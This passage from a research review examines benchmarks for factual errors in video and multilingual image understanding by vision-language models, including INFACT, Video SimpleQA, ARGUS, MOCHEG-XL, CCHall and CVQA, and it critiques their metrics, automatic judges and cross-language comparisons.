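- **Temporal intervention:** shuffled or reversed frames, for questions whose answer depends on order.

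Degradation and corruption should leave the correct answer unchanged, so the researchers measured how many initially correct answers a model kept. Shuffling or reversing the frames removes the basis for the original answer, so there they measured how many initially correct answers the model changed:

$$RR = \frac{N_{\text{right before and after}}}{N_{\text{right before}}} \qquad TSS = \frac{N_{\text{right before, changed after}}}{N_{\text{right before}}}$$

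They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and 12 open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen-VL, InternVL, PLLaVA, VideoLLaMA, ShareGPT4Video, Tarsier and NVILA families. Each received 16 frames per video. In the results for six of them below, the first figure in each cell is for faithfulness and the second for factuality (in %):

| | Base accuracy | Degraded picture, answers kept (*RR*) | Corrupted evidence, answers kept (*RR*) | Altered order, answers changed (*TSS*) |
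|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 / 75 | 90 / 91 | 92 / 91 | 54 / 72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69 / 68 | 87 / 91 | 88 / 89 | 32 / 40 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60 / 52 | 82 / 84 | 83 / 80 | 27 / 24 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56 / 54 | 79 / 80 | 78 / 75 | 21 / 34 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 61 / 50 | 83 / 87 | 83 / 78 | 21 / 0 |
| PLLaVA 13B | 46 / 41 | 76 / 81 | 79 / 76 | 1 / 0 |

Without the video, models answered only 26% to 31% of the questions correctly, so most questions do depend on it.

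The models did worst when the order of the frames changed. All except Gemini kept most of their answers after the frames were shuffled or reversed, which suggests that these models had not used the order. Any change of answer, even a random one, counts in a model's favor on *TSS*, but a control supports the measure, because seven open models changed 14% to 28% of their answers when order mattered and only 4.5% to 9% when it did not.

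The zeros in the factuality column, where eight of the 14 models never changed a correct answer, need more caution. Procedural questions have only two possible answers, so a model that always gives the same one would also score zero. Also, if a video's steps were already in the wrong order, shuffling its frames leaves them wrong, so a model is right to keep its answer.

Inserting false captions into videos made models lose far more correct answers than garbling the subtitles did. The open models kept 52% to 72% of their correct answers with false captions, while every model kept at least 88% with garbled subtitles. People who saw the videos with false captions still gave the original answer in about 89% of cases, so unclear questions explain little of the loss. A video model used as a judge may likewise accept a false claim if a caption in the video repeats it.

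Yang and colleagues report that corrupted evidence hurts models more than a degraded picture. This holds for factuality, but on faithfulness eight of the 14 models kept more answers with corrupted evidence than with a degraded picture. The averages for degraded pictures are also doubtful. The compression results for faithfulness and factuality are identical to three decimal places for all 14 models, which is very unlikely for two different sets of questions.

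They also conclude that accuracy on clean videos does not reliably carry over to altered ones. But across the models, the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.978 and a rank correlation of 0.969, so using altered videos barely changes the ranking. The altered videos do show how models fail.

In a trial with 500 of the videos, using more than 16 frames raised accuracy only a little, and using up to 32 did not consistently improve sensitivity to order.

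### Video SimpleQA: facts from outside the video

Unlike INFACT, which gives models answers to choose from, *Video SimpleQA* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks for short answers in the model's own words. Its 1,504 questions concern 1,079 videos from Wikimedia Commons, which average 201 seconds in length. GPT-4o drafted the questions from the videos and encyclopedic text. Trained annotators then revised them and checked the answers against authoritative sources such as Wikipedia.

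Each question links two to four facts. In one, the model must name the first chief justice of the home country of a short film's director. It has to recognise *Tears of Steel* from the video, then recall who directed it, that he comes from the United States, and that the country's first chief justice was John Jay. Annotators also wrote a separate question for each step.

Of the 33 models tested, o3 had the highest F-score, 66.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with 62.6. GPT-4o scored 49.3, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 39.5. Five people answered a sample of 200 questions and scored 90.6 when they could look things up and 66.5 when they could not, so o3 did about as well as people working from memory. Its small lead over Gemini is less certain, because o3 also graded the answers and because the researchers had removed questions that Gemini and three other models all answered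 correctly, which put those four at a slight disadvantage.

The table below shows the F-scores on each step and on the combined question for the 107 questions with four steps. The last column is the product of the four step scores, a rough prediction of the combined question's score if a model had to get every step right and its errors were independent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Combined question | Product of the steps |
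|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.9 | 89.7 | 95.3 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 28.3 | 69.8 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 47.7 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 85.4 | 92.5 | 80.9 | 47.0 | 38 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the first step, recognising what the video shows. This fits every model in the table except Gemini. But all four models scored higher on the combined question than the product predicts, and three scored higher on it than on the first step alone. A model can name the wrong film and still give the right country. Gemini's low score on the fourth step is hard to reconcile with its 69.8 on the combined question, so the separate questions may not have measured its knowledge properly.

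Supplying text from a web search raised Claude's overall score from 35.6 to 58.8, GPT-4o's from 49.3 to 61.3 and o3's from 66.3 to 69.0. GPT-4o generated the search terms from the video in each case, so part of Claude's gain may come from GPT-4o recognising things that Claude had not, rather than from the facts in the retrieved text.

Some of the test's questions may also be answerable from a single frame, although they are meant to require a stretch of video. One published example starts from a tourist attraction in Greece, which a single frame might be enough to identify. Asking the questions again with only one frame would show how many need the video.

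### Where the errors come from

To study why models fail, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, sorted 6,497 questions by the cause of error that each was meant to provoke, and tested 16 models on them. Most of the clips are shorter than 20 seconds. The causes are:

- **Conflict with prior knowledge:** the video contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a cook puts salt in her coffee.
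- **Conflict within the task:** the question does not fit the video or the options, and the model should say that there is no answer.
- **Limited ability:** mainly counting.

Weighted by the number of questions, the accuracy of three models was (in %):

| | Prior knowledge | Conflict within the task | Limited ability | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley-Eagle 7B | 67.7 | 20.7 | 56.6 | 61.3 |
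| GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54.4 | 14.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

The models differed most on questions that had no answer, which the overall score does not show. Valley-Eagle had the highest overall score of the 16 models, although it usually invented an answer to these questions. GPT-4o-mini was the only model to get more than 27% of them right. It also graded all the answers, including its own, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

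These results show which questions models fail, but they are weaker evidence about why. A model that overlooks the salt may have relied on what usually happens, or it may have failed to read the label on the jar. *ELV-Halluc* describes another cause that is specific to video, in which a model interprets individual frames correctly but combines them into an event that did not happen. For example, it correctly identifies a woman at a counter and later a man with a wallet, but reports that the woman paid.

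Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with video length and then fell. They suggest that longer clips offer more information, but that beyond some length the sampled frames miss the relevant part. But longer clips also come with different questions, so length may not be the reason.

### ARGUS: errors and omissions in free descriptions

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, had 23 models describe 500 videos in detail and compared the results with long reference captions, which average 477 words for about 26 seconds of video. The judge, GPT-4o, never sees the video. It reads both texts and does the following for each sentence of the model's description:

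1. It labels the sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action.
2. It decides whether the reference caption supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.
3. For a supported sentence, it names the matching sentence in the reference.

An unsupported sentence costs 1 point, whether the reference contradicts it or just does not mention it. Software then compares the order of the supported actions with their order in the reference, and each reversed pair costs 0.1. If *n* is the number of sentences and *d* the number of supported actions, the error score is

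$$\text{ArgusCost-H} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{total cost}}{(n-d) + 0.1\,\frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

For omissions, the two texts swap roles, and every reference sentence that the model's description does not support counts as missing.

The error score depends on the kinds of supported sentences in a description as well as the number of errors, so it is not the percentage of sentences that are unsupported. If a description has two unsupported sentences and eight supported visual descriptions, the score is 2/10, or 20. If six of those eight are instead actions in the right order, the denominator shrinks to 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, and the same two errors give a score of 36.

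Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest error score, 41, and an omission score of around 60. GPT-4o's error score was 44. The best open model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, scored 45 for errors but 85 for omissions, so it avoided errors partly by leaving things out. How a model divides the video can also affect the balance between accuracy and completeness. *Vript (2024)* reports higher precision for a model that described whole videos in general terms and higher recall for a version that described them scene by scene.

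Errors of order made up only about 1% to 4% of the total penalty. Reversing two events adds a tenth of the penalty for one unsupported sentence, so the models could still often confuse the order. The order may matter most to a reader who wants to know which driver braked first.

In a smaller trial, all five models omitted less when given up to 64 frames instead of two. The error scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and SmolVLM2 fell by 10 and 12 points, respectively, while those of Qwen2.5-VL and MiniCPM-V went up and down.

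### Questions or free descriptions?

Questions are easier to grade, and an evaluator can repeat them with an altered video, as INFACT does. But a question can also suggest an answer to the model. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models multiple-choice questions, some with misleading context. Average accuracy was 32.7% on the misleading questions, and the best models reached about 65% across all types. The misleading questions measure how easily a false hint sways a model, which may be a poor guide to what it writes when a user simply asks for a description.

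Rawal and colleagues compared models' ability to verify claims about a video with their ability to describe it accurately. They showed models the video and each sentence of the models' own descriptions, and asked whether the sentence was true. The appendix to *ARGUS (2025)* reports a correlation of −0.48 between accuracy on this task and the error score for descriptions over 50 videos. Better verification went with fewer errors in descriptions, but only moderately, so a verification test cannot replace a test of descriptions, or the reverse.

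Checking free descriptions covers whatever the model writes, but there is still little evidence that automatic judges do this as people would. For ARGUS, 26 volunteers watched videos, saw GPT-4o's verdict on each sentence and said whether they agreed. They agreed with 91% of the verdicts, but seeing a verdict first may have made them more likely to accept it.

In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a sentence as an error and the volunteers considered it true, typically because the reference caption had left out a visible detail. These sentences make up about 8% of the total, so if GPT-4o marked 40% of sentences as errors, about one in five of those marks was wrong. Four other text judges ranked the models in almost the same order as GPT-4o, but they relied on the same incomplete captions. Most of those captions were GPT-4o drafts that people had corrected, which may favour GPT-4o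 when it is the model being tested, whichever judge is used.

Khedia and colleagues provide a harder test of a judge that watches the video. Six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, described 196 clips, half of them no longer than ten seconds, and annotators corrected the descriptions. Depending on the model, the annotators accepted between 54% and 73% of the summaries without changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro separately listed the errors in the descriptions by five of the models. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected summary, there was only a 56% chance that Gemini had found fewer errors in the accepted one, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with reference texts, scored 51%.

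This comparison probably underrates the judge. Gemini's count also included errors in a timeline that accompanied each summary, while people judged only the summary. A second reviewer could edit the annotators' work, but no two people judged the same description independently, so it is unclear how often they would agree.

In the same study, annotators found more errors when they checked less video at a time. They recorded camera errors, such as mistaking a moving camera for a moving object, in 2.7% of descriptions when they read the summary and in 12.8% when they checked the timeline one interval at a time. This is partly because the timeline explicitly describes the camera, while the summary may not. Annotators also recorded other kinds of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often with the timeline, which is a good reason to check each claim against its own interval.

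None of these studies tested the whole procedure of splitting a free-form description into claims, assigning each claim a time interval in the video, and comparing a video judge's verdicts with those of people who had not seen the judge's. Such a test would need to measure how often the judge accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones, separately for brief events, the order of events, and sound, because a judge that is reliable on visible objects may fail on all three.

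## When the image and the language both change

An evaluation of Bengali descriptions of photographs has to adapt to both the language and the images, and the two adaptations have to be tested together. A judge that reliably checks Bengali claims against text and English claims against images may still do badly at checking Bengali claims against images.

Suppose a model correctly describes the photograph of the woman feeding pigeons in Bengali, using the pronoun *tini*, which can mean "he" or "she". A translator that sees only the text may write "He is feeding pigeons". A judge working in English then sees a woman in the photograph and rejects the claim. The judge is right about the English sentence, but the original Bengali claim was correct. Colour words cause similar trouble. Japanese speakers call a green traffic light *ao*, which translators usually render as "blue". In both cases, a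 translator that could also see the image might choose the right word.

### Four accuracies instead of one

To find out where a judge fails, an evaluator can give it the same claims under four conditions. The claims are in English or in the other language, and the evidence is either the image or a careful written description of it in the language of the claim. Suppose the judge agrees with native speakers on these shares of the claims:

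| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Text as evidence | 90% | 80% |
| Image as evidence | 75% | 55% |

With text, changing the language costs 10 points. In English, changing from text to the image costs 15. If the two losses simply added up, the judge would reach 90 − 10 − 15 = 65% on the other language with the image. It reaches only 55%, so the remaining 10 points belong to the combination:

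$$(75 - 55) - (90 - 80) = 10$$

An evaluator who had tested only the other three conditions would expect the judge to be ten points better than it is.

The size of this remainder depends on how one expects losses to combine. If each change removes a fixed proportion of the correct verdicts, the prediction is 90 × (80/90) × (75/90) = 66.7%, and the remainder is nearly 12 points. If half of the claims are true, a judge that guesses scores 50%, so a judge at 55% can't fall much further and the remainder may understate the problem. With 500 separate claims in each cell, the margin of error on the 10-point remainder is about seven points either way, although using the same claims in all four cells should reduce it.

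The same comparison can be made for the model under test. VisualSimpleQA's paired questions, with and without the image, fill the English column. The English and Chinese halves of SimpleVQA cannot fill a row because they contain different questions.

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) comes close to the full comparison, using science and mathematics questions in English and six Indian languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.8 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. Removing the image lowered its English accuracy by 15.5 points, a larger drop than in any of the other languages. The model therefore benefited more from the images in English, matching the pattern in the table above. The drops may also have been smaller in the Indian languages because accuracy was already lower there.

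### Signs, speech and places

Translating a question about a picture does not change the picture. If the photograph shows a shop in Lisbon, the sign is still in Portuguese when the question is in Bengali. In a video, the narrator still speaks Portuguese and the street is still in Lisbon. The translated test therefore measures whether a model can answer in Bengali about Portuguese text, not whether it can read a Bengali sign or recognise a street in Dhaka. *VLMEvalKit* (2024), a toolkit for running such tests, describes MTVQA, a benchmark for which people wrote the questions in nine languages to avoid this mismatch between the question and the text in the image.

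*MInfoVisQA* (2026) varies the language of the text inside the image separately from the language of the question. When the questions were in English and the text in the images was in another language, all 25 models did worse than when both were in English. The loss was about 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra, 13.0 for Qwen3.5-397B and 17.8 for Chart-R1. The images contain translated text in a new layout, so part of the loss may come from the translation or from how the text looks.

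The same benchmark also tests models in each language with the image, question and answer all in that language. Even a current model with a good average can do poorly in one language. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4%, but in Telugu Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

*MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) translated questions about long videos into five other languages without changing the videos. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were usually most accurate when the question was in the video's own language. Translating questions into English can therefore make a model look less accurate than it would be for a local user.

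Speech adds another possible source of error. A judge that cannot process a video's audio has to rely on a transcript, and if speech recognition is poor in that language, the judge may reject a correct report of what the narrator said. In *CCFQA*, Du, Liu and colleagues compare factuality in speech and text across languages, which could help measure how much accuracy a model loses when the input is speech instead of text.

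### MOCHEG-XL: translated claims, unchanged images

MOCHEG is an English fact-checking dataset of claims, with text and images as evidence. Each claim is labelled as supported, refuted, or lacking enough evidence for a verdict. In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) created MOCHEG-XL by translating the claims and text evidence into eight languages, four high-resource and four low-resource, with Google's translation service. The claim and the text evidence can each be in any of these eight languages or English, which gives 81 combinations. The images are the same in all of them.

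Their main model was Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model of the kind that a fact-checking organisation could run on its own computers. On 2,442 test claims, it was right 55.0% of the time when everything was in English, where guessing would give about 33%. Its accuracy in six of the other languages was (in %):

| | Only the claim translated | Only the evidence translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
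| Spanish | 54.6 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Japanese | 54.5 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Javanese | 48.3 | 47.7 | 45.2 |
| Welsh | 46.4 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Māori | 42.8 | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| Tigrinya | 40.1 | 37.0 | 35.0 |

Welsh evidence lowered the score by 12 points and a Welsh claim lowered it by 9, a small difference given that the evidence is usually far longer. Trieu and colleagues conclude that the language of the evidence causes most of the loss, but its effect was only slightly larger than that of the claim's language. The two losses also overlap, perhaps because a claim and a passage in the same language share names and other words. Adding the losses would predict 34.6% for a Welsh claim with Welsh evidence, eight points below the actual result.

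#### Did the translations keep the facts?

If a translation loses a fact, it can become impossible to reach the correct verdict. Trieu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare each translation with the English original and score it from 0 to 100. They instructed both models to accept natural paraphrases and to look for missing, added or changed facts. The two models gave similar scores, and Trieu and colleagues infer that the scores reflect preserved meaning rather than shared mistakes. They believe the translations into low-resource languages may contain minor grammatical errors but keep the core facts intact.

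Agreement between two models is weak support for this. Both may misread Māori in the same way, just as nine text judges provided only about as much information as two. The scores also raise doubts. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the Japanese evidence an average of 90.3 and the Māori evidence 76.6. Since the judges were supposed to ignore style, the gap of about 14 points suggests that the Māori passages lost some content. Having Māori speakers check a few hundred passages would resolve this better than adding a third model.

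Some of the loss does come from the model. ORBIT, the method that gives the paper its name, shifts the model's internal representations of a foreign text towards those of the English version, without changing the text itself. This raised accuracy with evidence in low-resource languages by an average of 2.1 points for Qwen3-VL and 3.9 for another small model, LFM2-VL 3B. The losses were 7 to 18 points, so translation errors could still account for much of the loss.

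#### Is the combination to blame?

Trieu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a failure to connect low-resource text with the images. Their own results nearly fill the four cells needed to test this. They ran six combinations of languages, such as a Māori claim with Welsh evidence, without the images as well. The text-only results come from MOCHEG's development set, and the only English result with images comes from its test set. It is therefore safest to calculate the loss from changing the language within each set and then compare the two losses:

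| | English, text only | Six combinations, text only | Loss | English with images | Six combinations with images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 54.3 | 36.2 | 18.1 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.4 | 33.8 | 11.7 | 48.1 | 37.3 | 10.7 |
| LFM2-VL 3B | 42.5 | 28.1 | 14.4 | 46.8 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

Changing the language reduced performance about as much without the images as with them, and Qwen3-VL lost somewhat more without them. There is no sign in these figures of an extra loss from combining images with a change of language. The models seem to have trouble mainly with the text.

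That does not prove that the connection between text and image works, because several of the six combinations already scored close to chance and could hardly fall further. The images also seem to matter little in this test. Qwen3-VL scored 54.3% in English without them and 55.0% with them, though on different claims. If a model can do nearly as well from the text alone, the test is a poor way to detect problems with images.

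#### Whose events?

The larger weakness for a multilingual evaluation is that the images and events remain those of the English set. A Tigrinya user might want to check a photograph of a local demonstration, with a banner in Tigrinya and a report from a local radio station. MOCHEG-XL instead contains claims that circulated in English, paired with machine-translated evidence and the original pictures. The event may appear in a model's English training data, which would make the test too easy, or the translation may be clumsier than a local journalist's writing, which would make it too hard. Trieu and colleagues acknowledge that the set leaves out culturally specific images, mixed languages and conflicting sources, and they present it as a diagnostic tool. It suits that purpose because identical content makes the 81 combinations comparable, but it cannot show how well a model checks claims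 for Tigrinya speakers.

### CCHall: errors in two languages about one image

In *CCHall*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to test language errors and image errors together. They took 900 items from each of four existing image collections. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote false versions of the answers or captions by adding a plausible object that is not in the image, and Google Translate translated the texts into nine languages, including French, Welsh and Swahili. People then reviewed the false versions and the translations.

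Each item shows an image with one answer in English and one in another language. The model has to say which of four cases applies:

1. Both answers are correct.
2. The English answer is correct, but the other one names an absent object.
3. Both are wrong in the same way.
4. Both are wrong, and they differ in meaning.

Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. GPT-4o scored 67.1%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 44.5%, and the four open models between 34.0% and 38.1%. GPT-4o reached 77.5% when several copies of the model debated the answer. Accuracy was highest in the high-resource languages and lowest in the low-resource ones, even though Zhang and colleagues picked the languages with the fewest translation errors in each group. The newest models tested date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

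The models' reported F1 score was 3.4 points lower on the fourth case than on the second, and 10.9 points lower than on the third. The design does not isolate the extra loss from combining the two changes, although these gaps look like it. A model can identify all four cases by judging whether the English answer fits the image and whether the two answers mean the same. It never has to compare the Welsh answer with the image. If it makes each of these two judgments correctly 82% of the time, independently, it will score 67%, like GPT-4o, even if it cannot check Welsh against a picture. Adding a fifth case, with a wrong English answer and a correct Welsh one, would remove this shortcut.

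### CVQA: local images and local questions

Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built *CVQA* country by country instead of starting from an English set. Fluent speakers who knew the local culture chose 5,239 images from 30 countries, using their own photographs where possible, and wrote 10,374 questions on subjects such as food, buildings, traditions and public figures. They wrote each question and its four possible answers in the local language, then translated them into English by hand. A second person from the same group checked each one. The set covers 31 languages in 39 country-language pairs, so Spanish in Mexico is separate from Spanish in Spain.

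Average accuracy for four of the models was (in %, with guessing at 25%):

| | Question in English | Question in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 |

The two commercial models, also the newest tested, did about equally well in both languages. The open models lost 14 to 17 points, though one of them, InstructBLIP, was built only for English. LLaVA's score on the Mongolian questions fell from 40% in English to 28% in Mongolian, barely above guessing.

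Each question has the same meaning and image in the English and local versions, so the difference between the columns comes from the language or the translation. Comparing countries is harder because, as Romero and colleagues point out, some groups wrote simple questions, such as what a dish is called, and others wrote questions that need deeper knowledge. Some pairs also have only about 200 questions, which gives a score of 75% a margin of error of about six points.

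CVQA covers only the two conditions with images. Naming the dish or building in the question instead of showing it would add the two without images, and would reveal whether a model failed to recognise a Mongolian dish or knew nothing about it. LLaVA's average score also dropped from 49.6% to 30% when the answer options were removed, so CVQA scores are likely to overstate how well a model would answer in its own words.

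*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a newer test for one country, suggests that knowledge may be the larger problem. It contains Polish questions about images in several categories. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.8% on image understanding and 39.9% on history and society, while GPT-5.4 scored 78.6% and 65.7%.

### Combinations without a tested judge

None of these benchmarks tests claim-by-claim checking of answers that a model wrote freely about an image in a language other than English. MOCHEG-XL uses existing claims, CCHall uses inserted errors, and CVQA uses questions with answer options. Native speakers have validated claim-level verdicts on Bengali biographies, and annotators have validated them on English image descriptions. Neither result guarantees that a judge can handle an image and another language together, as the four accuracies show.

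*Lost in Translation* (2026) tested vision-language judges on answers about images in 25 languages, and its results give some reason for optimism about strong judges. GPT-5 was right 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Several cheaper judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged between 71% and 78%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 56.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 40.8%. A judge that assesses whole answers equally well in English and Kazakh may still miss a single wrong colour or number, so these results don't replace a test on individual claims.

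The gap is widest for free-form answers about video in low-resource languages. *OmniHallu* (2026) includes human judgments of individual claims about video among its 10,000 samples, but it is designed to compare text, images, video and audio, not languages. MINERVA-Cultural varies the language of its questions about video, but it does not have people check the claims in free-form descriptions. Neither benchmark combines human checking of claims with a comparison across languages, though another may. Such a test would need annotators who speak the language and can watch and hear the whole video.
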